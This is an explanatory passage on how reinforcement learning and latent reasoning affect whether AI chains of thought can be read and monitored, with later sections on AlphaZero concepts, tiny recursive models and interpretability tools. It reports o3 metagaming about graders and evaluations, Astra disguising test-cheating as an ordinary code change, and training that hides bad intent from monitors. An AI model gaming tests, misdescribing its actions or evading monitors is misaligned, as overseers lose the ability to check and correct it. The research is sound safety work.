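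### Two languages in one chain of thought

R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its solutions became much longer. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the surge. In this case the style changed quickly, but the words kept their usual meanings.

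The model also began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and its reasoning was often hard to read. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on both languages. The mixing alone does little harm to monitoring, since a bilingual reader can follow it and software can translate it. It matters more as evidence that a reward for correct answers doesn't preserve even a basic convention like keeping to one language.

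For R1, the successor model, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and trained on those. During reinforcement learning it then added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. To test this reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages as training went on without the reward. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower.

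This fix did little harm to performance, at least for a small model, but it only counts words, so gibberish made of English words would get the full reward. It also rewards the reasoning itself. OpenAI tries to avoid this because it worries that the model will learn to write what the reward favours instead of its actual reasoning. DeepSeek's safety training for R1 also judged the reasoning along with the rest of the response. R1's usually readable text is therefore poor evidence of what training on answers alone would produce.

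Language mixing still occurs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

### Familiar words in new senses

OpenAI's o3 has produced some of the strangest published reasoning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task rather than about the task itself.

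Some of this reasoning used words the researchers hadn't expected. Early in training, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or overseeing it, even though the scenario contained no grader or overseer. It also came to use the name "Redwood", presumably from Redwood Research, more broadly. Across five sets of alignment tests, o3 used it more often than "OpenAI". METR, another evaluation organisation, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its tests to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake about the source, because the model seems to use the name for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. The grammar changed too. In one excerpt about its grade, o3 writes "Myself want to pass".

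A reader can work out most of these meanings from context or, as with "scoreboard", from the word's ordinary meaning. Some researchers therefore regard the terms as the kind of jargon any group develops, not as a new language. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find them, and a monitor that searched for "grader" or "test" would have missed them. The terms also appeared in reasoning that overseers particularly need to understand. Over the same period of training, the proportion of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

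In this small example of a representational break, the text looks the same but some of its meanings have changed. The change happened during ordinary capability training, with no reward for hiding anything.

### Passages that no one can follow

Other passages by o3 have no meaning that people can recover. One contains the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Words such as "overshadow", "marinade" and "vantage" recur in places where they make no sense, sometimes many times in a row.

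Researchers who compared o3's transcripts from before and after safety training attribute most of the extreme repetition to the safety training, not to the training that changed the meaning of "watchers". OpenAI's safety training method works partly on the text of the reasoning, so if the researchers are right, o3's best-known gibberish didn't come from rewarding answers alone.

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) looked for illegible reasoning in 14 reasoning models. Most of them, with the exception of Anthropic's Claude models, produced some and then gave readable final answers. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. On Jose's scale, where a higher score means less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 4.30, so DeepSeek's measures seem to have done little to make the reasoning more legible.

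Researchers who have read many of R1's chains of thought dispute that they are usually so hard to follow, and some suspected that faulty hosting software had garbled the text. They agree that o3's chains of thought are much stranger than the rest. Several later models from other companies, some more capable than o3, write in much more normal English, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models write less legibly. But outsiders generally don't know whether a company has trained its models' reasoning to look tidy, so they can't infer from a commercial model's clean text what would happen without such training.

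### Shorthand and missing steps

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so some developers penalise length during training. Even without a penalty, the reasoning has to fit within the maximum length the model can handle. Guan and colleagues point out that human language could be more compact, so training under such limits might produce a more efficient language that people can't read.

DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty, becomes terser as its reasoning goes on. It drops verbs and even the spaces between items in a list. But people who examined this shorthand in logic puzzles about animals found that it saved very few tokens. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full.

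This shorthand is longer than plain English, so training probably did not optimise it for length. The model more likely learned it from notes that people had written in a hurry. The occasional Chinese words in its reasoning also suggest this, because some contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical mistake when people type Chinese phonetically.

A model can also use fewer tokens by leaving out steps, which may leave a reader unable to follow the argument even when every sentence is clear. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and checking whether they could finish the task. They used 84,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models on three tasks. The reasoning of the highest-performing models and of the most efficient ones helped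 the weaker models least.

The same score also predicted how well weak monitors could check step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and logic, though the relation was weaker for reasoning that relied on facts. This is a practical problem because companies often use a cheaper model to monitor a stronger one. However, the study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or length penalties.

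### Removing the working altogether

Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber compressed a model's written working to nothing in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They first trained the model to write out its working in full. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples and continued training, so that the model had to produce the answer without them. They kept deleting tokens until the model went straight from the question to the answer.

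With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved more than half of the GSM8K word problems, also without writing any steps.

Coconut later used a similar schedule but replaced the deleted steps with continuous thoughts. With GPT-2 on GSM8K, it scored 34.1%, compared with 30.0% for Deng's method. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues analysed a model that had learned four-digit multiplication by Deng's method. They found that it computed products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and used attention to retrieve them when needed. The working had moved into the hidden states, where the researchers could still trace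 it, partly because they knew how multiplication works.

Multiplication suits this method because most of the digit products don't depend on one another, so a model can compute them in parallel. A long proof, in which each step needs the one before, would reach the limits on serial depth much sooner. A length penalty is less direct than Deng's schedule, since nobody decides which steps the model should drop, and a shorter solution earns more reward only if the answer is still right. But it also favours writing fewer steps, and as models become able to do more in a single pass, it will favour leaving out more of them.

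### Hidden meaning or residue

Odd text could help a model by carrying information in a code that people don't know, or by providing extra tokens that give the model more positions at which to compute, like the filler numbers in the Astra test. It could also be residue that does nothing. A monitor would be missing something in the text only if the text were a code. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by rewording the text, cutting it or replacing it.

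In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger had another model paraphrase the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained a student model on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing would have removed any code in the exact wording, so if the reasoning had relied on such a code, this student should have done worse than one trained on the original text. It did about as well on difficult mathematics problems. Unfamiliar phrasing can't have distorted the comparison, because the student had trained on the paraphrased style.

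The finding covers only one model, though, whose reasoning was easy to read in the first place, and it does not show that the reasoning was complete. Guan and colleagues later compared how well a monitor could judge several models' behaviour from their chains of thought, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. The monitor was an OpenAI model and may have been better at reading other OpenAI models. Even so, the two results are compatible, because text can contain no codes and still leave out what a monitor needs.

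Jose instead removed the illegible parts of a model's reasoning and had it answer from the rest. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts must have contained something useful, or at least their removal left the model with reasoning unlike what it normally works from. Jose then compared repeated attempts at the same question and found no link between legibility and correct answers. If the illegible text were an efficient code, one would expect attempts that used more of it to do better. It probably mixes useful steps with a lot of noise.

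An informal test suggests that the odd words o3 often uses in its reasoning are mostly noise that it has learned to ignore. A user put some of them into an otherwise normal prompt, and o3 did the task without remarking on them. When the user substituted other random words, o3 commented on them and they visibly influenced its answer. However, a model may treat a word in a prompt differently from the same word in its reasoning.

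None of this applies to "watchers" or "scoreboard", which plainly meant something in context. A monitor can therefore probably skip "illusions" but not "watchers". A paraphrase test might also fail to reveal that such words have changed meaning. If the paraphraser guesses the new meaning correctly or picks a close enough synonym, the model will perform as before, but a human reader could still misunderstand the original.

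### Monitorability over two large training runs

Guan and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured directly whether more reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. They built 13 evaluations in which one model, the monitor, reads what another has written and answers a question about its behaviour. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. In others, experts list every known way to solve a problem, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning. A third group uses tasks with a checkable outcome, such as an impossible programming task that a model can pass only by cheating.

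The score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike plain accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another. To test the metric, the researchers trained a small model with a reward for uninformative reasoning, and its score dropped sharply.

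Guan and colleagues then applied the evaluations to versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from different points in their reinforcement learning. Both models' monitorability rose at the start of training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using did not materially reduce monitorability, but stressed that they had studied only two runs. They still expect that, in principle, enough training will teach a model to compress its reasoning, and that length penalties will suppress any reasoning it doesn't need for the answer.

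One of the two models was o3, whose vocabulary was drifting during reinforcement learning. Its reasoning became stranger to human readers but no less useful to the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking. The monitor may have shared some of o3's habits, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could have inflated the scores for OpenAI's models. A company could therefore see stable scores from its automated monitors while its staff gradually lose the ability to check them.

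Because longer reasoning was easier to monitor, the researchers suggest that a company could use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a large one that reasons briefly. According to OpenAI, this can make the model much easier to monitor for a small loss of capability, though it takes more computing power. OpenAI trained only one model of each size for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

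### Training on answers that reaches the reasoning

OpenAI's approach depends on rewarding the model only for its results, not for its chain of thought, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. Pachocki explains that this is mainly why OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. If users had seen the reasoning, the company would eventually have had to train the model to keep it polite and harmless.

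In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues found that training models with a penalty based only on the final output can still make their reasoning less informative about bad behaviour. They identify two causes. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so learning to make answers look safe can also make the reasoning look safe. And because each answer follows from the reasoning before it, harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so training reinforces both.

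The second effect is hard to avoid because training applies a single number, A_i, to every token in the response. Drori and colleagues reduced the problem by separating the rewards, so that the penalty on the output no longer acted on the reasoning tokens. They also tried using different models for the reasoning and the output. With these measures they got a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training. It therefore seems that developers can reduce the leak if they change how they train.

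### What newer models have added

During the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki promised to write more about monitoring (TNW, 2026). The resulting essay, *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for declining monitorability, none of which is drifting vocabulary or unreadable text. The closest is that reasoning is mixed with supervised messages, which could allow the kind of leak that Drori and colleagues studied.

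The published findings on Astra also suggest that its reasoning is harder to monitor mainly because less of it is written down. The gap in monitorability between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol narrows when their chains of thought are equally long, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Some of the wording did change. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a way of cheating as a normal reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the UK's AI minister as saying that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret".

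Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had seen controllability fall more than tenfold when training OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra differed. Until it knows, the stable scores of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are a weak basis for predicting how controllability will change in the next large training run.

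## Learning from self-play, prediction and experience instead of text

Reinforcement learning changed o3's vocabulary, but the model started from human text, so even its strangest words once had human meanings. Some AI systems learn without that starting point, by playing against themselves, predicting video, or acting and observing the results. Training rewards them for winning or predicting well, whether or not their hidden states match categories that people use. Those states have no words attached, so researchers have to work out what a pattern of numbers represents, and people may have no name for it.

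Learning without text removes the natural-language prior, but the resulting concepts may still be familiar to people. People and machines play a game under the same rules, so some ideas may help both win. Chess is a good test case because people have been naming its ideas for centuries and AlphaZero learned the game without any of their writing.

### The human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a 2017 DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore where the moves might lead, so its choice is usually a little better than the network's output alone. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer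 to the actual result. The improved network then plays new games against itself to produce the next round of training data.

Earlier evidence that neural networks learn human concepts came from networks trained on human data, often with human categories as labels. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether a system trained without human data also learns human concepts. The researchers included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

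They wrote each human concept as a function that gives a number for any position. For example, the function for the "bishop pair" gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for scoring things like king safety and mobility. The researchers added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. Then they fitted a simple probe for every concept, at every layer and at many points in training:

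predicted value of the concept = w · z + b

Here z is the hidden state, which has 16,384 numbers at each of the 20 layers studied, and w is a list of weights. A penalty on the weights kept most of them at zero, so the probe itself couldn't do much computation. If it predicted a concept well, the network had probably already computed that concept.

Many of the probes succeeded. The researchers scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, after 64,000 of the million training steps. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, although the search mainly handles looking ahead. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on the pieces each side had left, and king safety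 and mobility became important only later. A second training run went much the same way.

Other concepts were hard to find. Probes for some pawn structures scored close to zero, perhaps because the penalty made it hard to track so many pieces at once. Threats were easy to read in early layers but much harder in later ones. The network may have used that information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

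Some of the probe's errors were understandable. In all 12 positions where it most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for such positions because its search always plays an exchange out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

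McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation, since the network might use something that tends to accompany a human concept rather than the concept itself. The method can also test only for concepts that someone has already defined, so it can't show how much else AlphaZero had learned. The study is still good evidence that a system can arrive at many human ideas without human data, which fits the broader claim that different models converge on similar representations.

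### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but human players didn't know. To find concepts without naming them first, they compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept the positions where the two chose different moves. Those positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

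For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line has more of some concept at every step, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the hidden state after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the hidden state after t moves of an inferior one. (If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Many vectors may satisfy these conditions. The researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and leaves out irrelevant detail.

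Many of the resulting vectors could have represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had agreed with the final version's choice less than 20% of the time, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. These students learned a concept much faster from its own examples than from random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

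The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, then extracted the main patterns in its hidden states for each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector better than those from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates. The filter tests novelty only indirectly, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in human games.

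Four of the world's best players (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The players saw only moves, with no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

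| Grandmaster | Puzzles per test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were small. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player solved only one more. The later puzzles may also have been easier. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, a comparison that the experiments on student networks included, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to its style.

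In one of the puzzles, the natural move takes White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king less secure. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

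In another case, the lesson failed to teach a concept that involved playing for space even when behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first test but rejected it in the second, because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

AlphaZero surprised the grandmasters by how it combined two old ideas, provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen, and by when it used them. Schut and colleagues attribute this to its different priorities. It gives less weight to material than human players do and more to space and active pieces, and it has no opening principles to follow. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of using existing knowledge, and most of their examples seem to be of that kind.

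The study therefore shows that people can learn a concept that is missing from human practice. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the method selected concepts that were simple in form and easy to teach to another network. The study also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. AlphaZero's search supplied matched pairs of better and worse plans, and the students were grandmasters, who are among the few people able to follow them. The grandmasters learned to choose better moves, which is different from being able to tell from AlphaZero's hidden states which concept it is using during a game.

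### Small networks that refine an answer

AlphaZero needed millions of positions from its own games. Some newer puzzle solvers also use no human text but learn from about a thousand tasks. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters and was published in June 2025 by Sapient, a company in Singapore. Its two modules, each a four-layer transformer according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), take turns updating the hidden state. The module that updates more often is supposed to work out details, and the other is supposed to plan. After a few rounds, the model produces a complete answer and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, an outer loop runs the process again to improve the answer.

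Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on a hidden set and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then tested which parts of the system were responsible for its performance.

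The two-speed design mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of its score without any tuning. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. Models trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher even when limited to one pass during testing.

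The training data explained even more. HRM trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, but not on the test grids themselves. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 of HRM's 960 training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. When it answers, the model receives a puzzle's code number but not its examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't part of its training. ARC Prize compares training to writing a small program for each puzzle into the network's weights. People can inspect the grid after each refinement, but the rule the network applies never appears in readable form.

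*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than many large language models of the time. According to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the network keeps the question x, its current answer y and a hidden state z. It updates z several times using all three, then uses z to update y, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

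These results are impressive for such small networks, but large language models have since scored much higher on the same benchmarks. By December 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the news summary *ARC Prize 2025* (2025). GPT-6 Astra later scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1 without writing any reasoning. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which appeared in November, continues the work on tiny solvers.

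Developers have gone back to language to make the approach more general. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) points out that the original HRM couldn't produce open-ended text, and builds the same idea into a small language model. Sapient made the largest change in May 2026 with *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens of instructions and responses. Before the model writes each token, its fast module runs three times and its slow module once, and then both repeat the sequence. Training took 1.9 days on 16 GPUs. The model scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These scores made it competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had trained on at least 100 times as many tokens.

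Much of this efficiency came from the training method. Ordinary language models learn to predict every token in a text, but HRM-Text learned to predict only the responses and could attend to each instruction in both directions. With the same amount of computation, these two changes raised an ordinary transformer's GSM8K score from 48.4% to 75.1%. Switching to the HRM design added another 9 points. Without the two training changes, the switch added 18 points, so the recurrence seems to help too.

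The researchers also tried TRM's simpler design. At 600 million parameters, it performed about as well as HRM but needed twice the computation. At 1 billion parameters, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation equal, training became unstable. By August 2026, another HRM language model had appeared, *Mimir* (2026), with about 1.8 billion parameters. Its developers classify it as a looped transformer. Like other looped transformers, these models still learn what words mean from text. So far, therefore, the recursive design works without language only on narrow puzzles. Its more general form changes how a language model computes but doesn't replace language training.

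### Predicting meanings instead of words

Another group of models predicts embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a whole sentence, image or stretch of video. Similar content gets similar numbers. Meta's Large Concept Model, from December 2024, predicts an embedding for the next sentence (the "concept" in its name) instead of the next token. Its largest version has 7 billion parameters. An existing encoder trained on human language produces the embeddings, and a matching decoder turns the model's predictions back into text. Such a model doesn't write word by word, but its steps are still readable as long as its predictions stay close to embeddings the decoder can handle.

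*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor et al., 2026) applies the idea to images and video. The model learns to predict the embedding of a text that answers a question or describes a scene. "The dog is running" and "a dog runs past" are different strings of tokens, but their embeddings are similar, so the model can learn the content without having to predict the exact wording. People wrote the texts, so human language still shapes what the model learns to predict.

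This is much less true of V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns mainly from video. An encoder turns video into embeddings, and a predictor learns to fill in the embeddings of missing parts from the rest. Predicting embeddings instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The encoder learns its own embeddings during training, without being given a list of objects or events to represent, and it doesn't come with a decoder that turns them into sentences.

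Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* describes two phases of training, first on video and then on robot data. According to the research summary *V-JEPA 2*, the first phase used images and over a million hours of internet video, and the second used only 62 hours of robot recordings. After the second phase, the model could predict the results of a robot's actions well enough to plan them. A successor from March 2026 was better at grasping objects with a real robot.

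V-JEPA 2 is small compared with the leading language models, with 1.2 billion parameters according to The Decoder's *Meta's latest model highlights the challenge AI faces in long-term planning*. It is general in that the same representations help with recognising movements, anticipating actions and controlling robots. But it can't write a proof or hold a conversation, and it needs a language model to answer questions about a video. For now, such models add an understanding of the physical world to language models and don't replace them.

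If a language model came to rely on video embeddings for its reasoning, a monitor would need a way to read them. Researchers could probe them for concepts such as weight or solidity, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess concepts. But McGrath's team had Stockfish's ready-made functions for many of those concepts, and no comparable program exists for everyday physics.

### The case for learning from experience

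In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI to move beyond human forms of thought. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that a system can't become superhuman across many important fields by imitating people alone. High-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out, and it doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years.

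The rewards would then come from measurements instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could still set the goals. A separate network would translate a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of measurements and adjust that combination in response to feedback.

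Silver and Sutton make two arguments about how such agents would think. The first is that human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thinking, even though a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm by writing to its own context. An agent that learned how to think from experience might find a better medium, perhaps one based on continuous vectors. The second is that agents will have to do experiments to get beyond current human ways of thinking, as people did to get beyond earlier ones. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics.

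The historical argument is convincing about agents developing new concepts, but it gives little reason to expect their reasoning to become illegible. People stopped explaining the world with spirits and adopted Newton's mechanics, and later quantum mechanics, but they kept expressing their ideas in words and equations. An agent could make similar discoveries and still write them down. The efficiency argument is about the medium of reasoning, but training may not find a better medium even if one exists. Coconut needed written steps to guide its training, although a larger model with more training might not.

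Silver and Sutton's main example of non-human reasoning is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language that people designed, and software checks every step. As with AlphaZero's moves, people can follow what the system did even if they don't understand why. Much of an agent's experience could be readable in this way, at least in mathematics and programming.

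Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also warn that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it, and developers could correct a bad reward gradually. Learning from the physical world also takes time, which might slow self-improvement. This would do little to slow an agent in mathematics or programming, where it can run millions of trials on a computer.

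So far, developers have mostly used learning from experience to further train models already pretrained on text. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek-R1 as an early sign of the "era of experience", but even R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text.

Silver is now trying to do without that starting point. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe its plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system would learn everything from its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific discoveries, and might even reinvent language. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested, and NVIDIA is working with the company on infrastructure for very large-scale reinforcement learning. These announcements describe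 the company's plans and infrastructure, but give no results that show how general such a system can become.

If the plan works, the system will probably still learn human language, because people will be part of its environment. Silver and Sutton compare such a system to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though much of that experience involves people. The system would learn words because they get useful responses from people, but its training would not require it to think in them.

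## How far latent reasoning can be translated back

If a model reasons in hidden states, people may still be able to translate those states into words. Researchers have tried this on several of the designs described so far, mostly with tools built for ordinary language models.

### Tools for reading hidden states

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post. A language model normally uses only the last layer's hidden state to compute probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. If a model is partway through computing (36 + 59) × 4 − 17 and the lens gives "95" a high probability, the model has probably finished the addition. Researchers can also apply this final step to a continuous thought, to see which word the model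 might have written in its place.

The lens can name only single tokens, so it can't express an idea that takes a sentence. It also works poorly when a layer stores information in a different form from the final layer. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is meant to fix the second problem. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each result of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens averages many of these tables to estimate how a middle layer's numbers affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts hidden states into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In early experiments, this version more reliably found the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

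Probes can pick up information that a lens misses, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. As with AlphaZero, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information it finds.

To test that, researchers use activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In the example, they could replace the vector that seems to hold 95 with one from a problem where the sum was 100. If the answer changes from 363 to 383, the model was using that vector to store the sum.

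The newest tools are language models that describe hidden states in sentences. Researchers train one kind, called activation oracles, on hidden states whose contents they already know. Natural language autoencoders learn without such examples.

### Continuous thoughts that a model doesn't need

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether models use their continuous thoughts, since there is little point in translating one that the model doesn't use. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six continuous thoughts, and then cut the latent reasoning short after zero to five thoughts.

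On two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and the easier PrOntoQA, the latent models almost always gave the same answer without any continuous thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps on these puzzles before their answers stopped changing. On arithmetic word problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, the latent models needed some of their continuous thoughts.

Coconut had beaten other models on ProsQA, but this advantage came from its training. Latent models are trained on written solutions, while the models that answer immediately had been trained only on questions and answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this difference by training single models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. On both sets of puzzles, Coconut then did equally well with and without its continuous thoughts, and CODI's two scores were within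 0.4 percentage points of each other.

This fits the earlier finding that blank pause tokens helped on ProsQA about as much as continuous thoughts did. It also weakens the claim that Coconut solves these puzzles by following several branches in its vectors. The models may still do some searching in the vectors, or while they read the puzzle, but they don't need the vectors to get the answer. The result doesn't affect Zhu and colleagues' proof, and it may not apply to the two-layer model they trained from scratch.

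Another group of researchers ran the same kind of comparison on a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. On GSM8K, the model scored 36.7% when it answered immediately, 41.6% with continuous thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, continuous thoughts raised its score from 67.8% to 83.3%, but made no difference on questions that needed only common sense. In these models, then, the vectors are more likely to contain reasoning when the problem involves arithmetic.

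### Recovering the arithmetic

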